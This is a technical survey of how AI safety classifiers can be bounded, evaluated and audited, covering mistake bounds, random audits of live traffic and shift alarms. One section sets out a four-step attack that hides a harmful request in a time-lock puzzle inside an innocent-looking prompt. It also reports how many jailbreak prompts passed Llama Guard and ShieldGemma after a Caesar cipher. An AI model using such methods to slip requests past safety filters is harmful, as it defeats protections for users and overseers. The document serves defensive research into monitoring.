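Testable learners are designed to save computation. Step 2 of Rejectron requires finding the classifier with the fewest errors on an arbitrary labelled dataset, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes. Testable learners for linear classifiers are efficient when D has a convenient shape, such as Gaussian, and assume nothing about the shape of Q. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends this result to neural networks with one hidden layer, for bounded training distributions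 that meet a condition on their tails.

Klivans and colleagues showed in 2026 that if D can be any distribution, testable learning is as hard as rejecting requests one by one. If an algorithm rejects a batch of m requests from Q but accepts a batch of m from D, then replacing the requests from D with requests from Q one at a time must, at some step, raise the probability of rejection by at least a constant times 1/m. That step gives a test that can tell whether a single request came from D or Q slightly better than chance.

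The next task is to combine many weak tests into a strong one. Klivans and colleagues split the requests into regions. In each region, either the algorithm accepts or nearly all the requests come from one of the two distributions. AdaBoost can fail here because it changes the weights of the examples, and the algorithm may accept the reweighted batch and return a classifier that is accurate only for the new weights.

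An efficient testable learner for linear classifiers and arbitrary D would therefore solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even if all the data had a margin. The difficulty disappears if the learner can choose examples and request their labels before receiving the batch. A company's experts could provide these labels, but the result still assumes that a linear rule labels every request correctly.

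### Mistake bounds without a distribution

If a developer learns the true label after every request, she can bound the total number of mistakes without assuming that the requests are drawn from a distribution. The classic example is the perceptron, a linear classifier that starts with all its weights w at zero and predicts the sign of w·x for each request x. After each mistake, which includes any case where w·x is zero, it adds y·x to w, where y is the true label, +1 or -1.

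Suppose no request vector is longer than R, and some fixed vector u of length 1 separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones with margin γ, so that y(u·x) ≥ γ for every request vector x with label y = ±1. Then the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes.

The proof follows w through k mistakes.

- Each mistake adds y·(u·x), which is at least γ, to u·w. After k mistakes, u·w is therefore at least kγ.
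- Each mistake changes the squared length of w from ‖w‖² to ‖w‖² + 2y·(w·x) + ‖x‖². The middle term is zero or negative, because the prediction was wrong. The squared length therefore grows by at most R² each time, and after k mistakes ‖w‖ is at most R√k.
- Since u has length 1, u·w can't exceed ‖w‖. So kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ (R/γ)².

With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes on any sequence that meets the margin condition, however long. This limit holds even if the user reads the weights before choosing each request. Like the i.i.d. margin bound for linear probes, it doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. A margin of 0.01 raises the limit to 10,000.

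The main difficulty for a safety classifier is getting labels. A user whose harmless request is blocked may complain, but an attacker who gets an answer will not report the miss. Labels also take time, which delays updates. Suppose the classifier can make at most 100 mistakes when the company updates it after each one. If the company instead updates it after every 1,000 requests, using one mistake from each batch, at most 100 batches can contain mistakes. But the classifier could misclassify all 1,000 requests in each of those batches, so the limit rises to 100,000.

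The margin condition must also hold for future attacks, and attackers can look for requests that violate it. Let L be the total amount by which requests fall short of the margin γ. The same proof then shows that the number of mistakes k satisfies kγ ≤ R√k + L. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, a request of length 1 on the far wrong side of the boundary falls short by 1.1. One hundred such requests give L = 110 and raise the limit from 100 mistakes to 1,485.

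For classes without a margin, the Littlestone dimension plays the role that the VC dimension plays for i.i.d. samples. It is the largest number of times an adversary can choose a request and declare the learner's answer wrong, whatever the learner answers, while some classifier in the class still fits every label given. If the true rule is in the class, this is also the lowest limit on mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee.

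The number of mistakes an adversary can force can be far larger than the VC dimension. Thresholds on a line have a VC dimension of 1, but if there are 1,024 possible thresholds, the adversary can force ten mistakes by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. If the threshold can be any real number, the adversary can force mistakes forever. A margin prevents this for linear classifiers because the perceptron's mistake bound is then finite.

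### Prompts that a weak filter cannot recognise

The results so far give conditions under which a classifier can do well. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some harmful prompts defeat every filter that is much faster than the model it protects. The proof hides a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a set number of steps and that extra computers cannot speed up.

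The puzzle consists of a number n, which is the product of two secret primes, and a random number r. The solver starts with r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The final remainder is the solution. With n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the solution is the remainder of 2^1,024, which normally takes ten squarings. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes, so they can replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60. That is 4, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that there is no known way to find them from n in a reasonable time.

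The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request with its solution as the key. With some further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A language model that writes innocent prompts normally uses random bits to choose each word. The attacker gives it these bits instead, and it writes a prompt that looks ordinary.
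3. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.
4. The protected model works out the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

The theorem shows that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and an attacker for which this works. The model nearly always behaves like a normal one on ordinary prompts. The proof relies on the assumption that the puzzle has no faster solution, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

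Real filters meet some of the theorem's conditions. They are usually much smaller than the models they protect. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, cites Llama Guard 4 as an example, a filter from Meta with about 12 billion parameters. The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals, and *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that most production systems use separate guard models of this kind. The theorem does not cover the probes that Anthropic and Google have described, because these read the model's activations.

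The least realistic condition is that the model must recover the hidden bits and carry out a long exact calculation. The 2025 version says that this behaviour may be "contrived". The theorem rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but a filter for one particular model may still work well.

A filter that reads the reply has another chance to catch the attack. Ball and colleagues prove a second theorem about such filters, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but only when recognising the harm takes more computation than the filter can perform. They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build if harmful replies are easy to recognise.

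Their experiments used simple ciphers instead of time-lock puzzles. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts in plain text and 88% after a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places. Google's ShieldGemma let through 79% in plain text and 92% after the cipher. These percentages count prompts that passed the filter, whether or not a model could decode and answer them. A filter could also learn to block text that looks encoded, but the theorem's prompts look ordinary.

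*No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies to filters of any speed. If a model can produce any text, an error-free output filter exists only if some program can always determine whether a text is forbidden. If no such program exists for a policy, every filter is wrong on infinitely many outputs. But those outputs may be very rare, so the result sets no minimum for the average error rate.

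### The five results compared

| Type of result | What it establishes | What replaces i.i.d. requests from D | Can a safety classifier meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation and importance weighting | A bound or estimate for the error rate under Q | Q is close to D and one classifier does well on both, or the density ratio is known | Sometimes for new customers, not for adaptive users |
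| Robustness to bounded changes | An error rate close to the best possible against the adversary | Each request is a draw from D plus a limited change | For small edits, not for free rewording |
| Abstention and testable learning | Few errors on the requests it accepts | A batch of unlabelled requests, and a fixed true rule within a known class | Partly, in daily checks for attacks that make up much of a batch |
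| Online mistake bounds | A limit on the total number of mistakes | True labels after each request, and a margin or a finite Littlestone dimension | Rarely, because attackers do not report misses |
| Filtering impossibility | Some harmful prompts pass every fast filter | A hard puzzle, a much slower model that can solve it, and a filter that cannot see inside the model | Many filters are fast and external, but the model is artificial |

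## Estimating errors in live traffic by random audit

A company can estimate how many harmful requests its safety classifier let through last month by auditing the log of requests that passed. An auditor draws a random sample from the log, and experts label it. The estimate requires no assumptions about users. It is valid even if they adapted to the classifier or copied one another's attacks, because the log no longer changes and all the randomness comes from the auditor's draw.

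### Why the audit needs no assumption about users

Suppose N requests got past the classifier. Let y_i be 1 if request i was a miss and 0 if it was harmless, so the number of misses is M = Σ y_i. The auditor gives each request a probability π_i of entering her sample. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, counts each miss in the sample as 1/π_i misses:

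M̂ = Σ y_i/π_i, summed over the requests in the sample.

If a miss had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, the auditor counts it as 1,000 misses, to make up for the 999 times in 1,000 that the sample would have left it out.

To see that the estimate is right on average, let I_i be 1 if the auditor draws request i and 0 if she doesn't. Then M̂ is the sum of I_i·y_i/π_i over all N requests. The users settled every y_i before the audit began, so only I_i is random, and its expected value is π_i. The expected value of M̂ is therefore

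Σ π_i·y_i/π_i = Σ y_i = M.

This holds however strongly the requests depend on one another. If Dan sent 1,000 copies of a known miss, they add 1,000 misses to the log and exactly 1,000 to the expected value. But the auditor has to know the selection probabilities, give every request some chance of selection, and get correct labels.

If the auditor decides independently whether to draw each request, the variance of the estimate is Σ y_i·(1 - π_i)/π_i. Harmless requests add nothing to it, and the misses she was least likely to draw add the most.

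### Auditing ten million requests

Suppose the classifier let through ten million requests last month, and 1,000 of them were misses. Of the misses, 900 were among the 100,000 requests that scored nearest the blocking threshold. The other 100 were confident misses, which scored far below it. The company can afford to label 10,000 requests.

If the auditor draws all 10,000 at random, she finds one miss on average, and each miss she finds adds 1,000 to her estimate of the total. She has a 37% chance of finding none.

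She could instead draw 8,000 from the 100,000 borderline requests and 2,000 from the other 9.9 million, so that each borderline request has an 8% chance of being selected. She finds about 72 of the 900 borderline misses and estimates their number as 72/0.08 = 900. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is about 100.

Each of the other requests has only a 1 in 4,950 chance of being selected, so she will probably find none of the 100 confident misses. Finding none in 2,000 shows only that they make up less than 0.15% of these requests, by the zero-error bound for held-out samples, so there could be up to about 15,000 of them.

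| Labels near the threshold / elsewhere | Standard error, borderline misses | Limit on confident misses if she finds none (95%) | Standard error, all misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 9,900 (about what a uniform draw gives) | 940 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,300 / 7,700 | 190 | 3,900 | 410 |
| 8,000 / 2,000 | 100 | 14,800 | 710 |

The middle row has the smallest standard error for the total, although most of its labels go to requests far from the threshold. The auditor can't calculate the best split in advance, because it depends on how many misses each group contains. She also can't rely on the standard error she computes from her sample. With the 8,000/2,000 split, it will usually be about 100, because the confident misses she didn't find add nothing to it.

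The auditor also needs labels for blocked requests to estimate the miss rate. Suppose experts label all 5,000 blocked requests and find 4,000 harmful. With 900 estimated misses, the miss rate is 900/4,900, or 18%. If there were also 14,800 confident misses, the rate would be 80%.

Auditing by score distance therefore finds borderline errors efficiently but does little to find confident misses, which adaptive users have reason to look for. Some attackers will stop at the first version of a request that passes, which may score just below the threshold. But a disguise that completely hides the harmful content gives the request the score of a harmless one, and is more likely to keep working when others copy it.

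### How platforms run such audits

Social networks already use random audits to measure what their moderation misses. Google's *Transparency Report* gives a quarterly estimate of the share of YouTube views that go to rule-breaking videos, based on a sample of views that reviewers check. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explains that the time taken to remove a video doesn't show how many people saw it before it was removed.

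*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes how Pinterest samples content for labeling every day, using its moderation models' risk scores to set each item's chance of selection. The scores do not serve as labels or exclude any content from sampling, and reweighting corrects for the unequal chances. Estimates therefore stay comparable when Pinterest changes its enforcement thresholds.

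*Active Measurement* also retrains the scoring model on each new batch of labels. The estimate stays unbiased even if the model is poor, though a poor model makes it less precise.

When violations are very rare, a point estimate can mislead. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (Torabi, 2020) considers violations that make up between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 items, with only a few thousand labels available. It recommends reporting the upper confidence limit. For the confident misses above, that would be 14,800 instead of the point estimate of zero.

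### Stopping at any time

An auditor who wants to check her results after every label and stop once the upper limit on the error rate is low enough can use a confidence sequence. It gives an interval after every label, and with 95% probability all the intervals contain the true value. The Clopper-Pearson limit doesn't allow this kind of stopping because it assumes a sample size fixed in advance. *RiLACS* (2021) uses confidence sequences to audit elections. Officials sample ballots until the whole interval supports the announced winner, and they can continue sampling without raising the risk of a wrong confirmation.

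*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) builds confidence sequences from imaginary bets. Suppose an auditor samples requests uniformly at random and wants to rule out a miss share of 0.1%. She starts with $1 and, before each request is labeled, bets that it is not a miss, at odds that would be fair if the share were 0.1%. If the share is 0.1%, she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so she can rule that share out if she reaches it. The confidence interval contains every share she has not yet ruled out.

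How much she stakes determines how many labels she needs:

- If she stakes everything each time, each harmless request raises her money by about 0.1%, and she reaches $20 after 2,995 of them. That matches the fixed-sample bound, but a single miss leaves her with nothing.
- If she stakes half, she needs about 6,000 labels, and a miss only halves her money. With one miss she needs about 7,400 labels. A fixed-size audit with one miss would need about 4,750.

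The method also works with unequal selection probabilities, so the auditor can use an AI score to choose what to label. Shekhar and colleagues designed it for accountants who don't know how accurate their AI system is on a new company's records. If the score is uninformative, the method adjusts to stop using it.

These confidence sequences cover one fixed log, but a deployed classifier produces a new log every day. If the company computes a separate 95% interval each day, about 18 a year may be wrong. To be 95% confident that all the intervals are correct, it can assign day k a failure probability of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), as the 1998 proof did for poll sizes. By day 365, the upper limit for a sample with no misses is then about five times as high as an ordinary 95% upper limit.

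### Labels and access

Labelling 10,000 requests a day takes many experts, so companies use language models for most of it. The Pinterest paper reports that this made labelling about 15 times faster and more than ten times cheaper than human review, at comparable quality. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* (2026) explains that an imperfect labeller can still give a good estimate if the company measures the labeller's errors and corrects for them. The correction requires the labeller's sensitivity (the share of harmful requests it labels harmful) and specificity (the share of harmless requests it labels harmless).

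The correction is difficult when misses are rare. As with held-out samples, if the true share of misses is 0.01%, a labeller that wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless requests as harmful reports about 11 times as many misses as there are. If the company estimates that 0.1% error rate from 10,000 harmless requests, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%, a range wider than the share of misses it wants to estimate.

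Experts can re-check every request the labeller marks as harmful, which is only about 11 in 10,000, but they would still miss attacks that fool both the labeller and the classifier.

Some attacks can't be detected from any single request. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an OpenAI manager's example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. An auditor can look for such attacks by sampling whole accounts instead of requests. The same estimator works, but an account takes much longer to label than a request.

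Privacy rules may also prevent an audit. Some of OpenAI's business customers have zero data retention. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), staff cannot view these customers' requests even when an automated system flags them, except for images of suspected child sexual abuse.

Anthropic requires most business customers to let it store requests to its most capable models for 30 days. But *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that no staff can read these requests by default. Staff can review them only through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated flag. If reviewers could open only flagged conversations, the sampling probability π_i would be zero for every unflagged miss, and no reweighting could account for those misses.

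Customers could do the labelling themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which a customer can keep its own logs and have its staff review the flags. Those staff could also label a random sample and report only the results. Anthropic would then have to trust their labels, and an attacker with a business account would have no reason to report honestly. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the system is rolling out in phases from autumn 2026, and that eligible customers can use zero data retention until then.

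Even a perfect audit measures only past traffic. If someone publishes a working attack on 1 October, the September audit won't reflect its effect. Using September's miss rate as a forecast again assumes that future requests will resemble past ones. Also, if ten million requests include only a handful of very serious misses, a random sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none of them.

### Alarms that need no labels

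Because labels are slow and expensive, companies may also watch for changes in the classifier's scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested an alarm based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, across all possible scores, between the share of recent requests below a score and the share of a reference sample below it. Leong set the alarm level by running the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts.

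The main test used four classifiers and five kinds of shift, in 800 runs. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as jailbreaks or paraphrases of harmful prompts. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm went off after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm went off about 40 requests after the change on average. Every shifted stream eventually set off the alarm, so the remaining runs failed because of false alarms.

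These shifts were very large, because the streams changed abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where shifted requests made up a constant share of traffic, the same alarm needed a share of 20% to detect 80% of shifts, whereas the misses in the audit example made up 0.01% of traffic.

The alarm also reacts to harmless changes in traffic. When Leong drew harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong ran this test on only one classifier.

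A shift alarm therefore doesn't estimate the error rate. Scores can change when the error rate doesn't, for example because a company gains customers who write fiction. One of Leong's five shifts hid harmful passages in long harmless texts, but the software kept only the first 1,000 characters. The alarm still went off, although 200 of the 300 prompts then contained no harmful text. Errors can also increase without a visible change in scores if attackers find harmful requests that score like harmless ones.

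### Reweighting after a shift

After an alarm, a company could try to correct its old labelled sample by importance weighting, but it would have to estimate the probability ratios. Leong estimated them by training a logistic classifier to tell old requests from new ones by their embeddings, then used them to adjust a rule for when the safety classifier should abstain.

Reweighting failed for three of the four safety classifiers. Their embeddings had 768 to 4,096 dimensions, enough for the logistic classifier to separate a few hundred old and new requests perfectly. It therefore rated every old request as extremely unlikely under the new distribution and gave each one the minimum weight of 0.1. The reweighting had no real effect because all the weights were equal, and it produced no error message.

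Some of this can happen without any shift. When Leong split one set of ordinary requests at random, the logistic classifier memorised its training examples, so it told the halves apart with 94% accuracy in training but did no better than chance on new requests.

After a shift to jailbreak prompts, Leong tried compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers for two classifiers, and the weights varied again for both. For Llama Guard, the abstention rule's prediction then included the correct label 88.5% of the time, up from 55.5%. But the old sample contained only harmless requests and the new one only requests labelled harmful, so the result is weak evidence about realistic traffic.

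### Predicting which decisions are wrong

A monitor could also try to estimate errors directly. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, train probes on a safety classifier's internal state to predict whether each decision is wrong. They use one probe for requests the classifier passes and another for those it blocks. The average prediction estimates the error rate if the probes are calibrated to current traffic. Calibrated here means that decisions rated 10% likely to be wrong are wrong 10% of the time.

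The probes' average calibration error was 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on test data similar to their training data. That is accurate enough to correct many individual decisions, but the error is more than 100 times the 0.01% share of misses in the audit example. New attacks can make the calibration worse.

Sandoval and Topcu use the predictions for two purposes. The first is to reverse decisions that are probably wrong. On two datasets, the reversals made all three classifiers agree more often with the verdicts of a language model applying a written safety policy, and caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items the classifiers had let through.

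The audit's second purpose is to raise an alarm when traffic changes. In a test of this, requests from a harm category missing from the probes' training data slowly rose to 30% of traffic. The audit alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, after about 420 of these requests had arrived. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs on clean traffic. A simple score alarm also went off in all 100 runs, slightly later, at 13.4%, but had no false alarms in the 90 clean runs.

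An alarm led to an audit of at least 300 labelled requests, which Sandoval and Topcu used to retrain the probes. When they ran several campaigns one after another, two set off no alarm. Without an audit, they had no labels for those two campaigns and could not confirm that they were harmless.

Probes that saw only the classifier's score caught far fewer misses than probes on its internal state, because misses often "sit behind confident safe verdicts". All the attacks were simulated, and the method needs access to the classifier's internals.

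In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained a separate model to judge whether a classifier's decision is correct, for services where staff are not allowed to read users' requests. They tested it on 13 public datasets, holding out each in turn. IBM's Granite Guardian was right 58% of the time on average, and the best judging model assessed its decisions correctly 84% of the time.

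The predicted probabilities were much less reliable. Even the best-calibrated model was off by about 20 percentage points on average, so Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the predictions to rank decisions, not to estimate accuracy in production. They also tested a version for services where even a model isn't allowed to read the text. It received only a noisy string of bits derived from each request's embedding, and its rankings were considerably weaker.

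A ranking can still make a random audit more efficient. If a second model flags some confident misses, the auditor can select those requests with a higher probability than their score distance would suggest. As long as every other request has some chance of selection, a bad ranking can make the estimate less precise but won't bias it.
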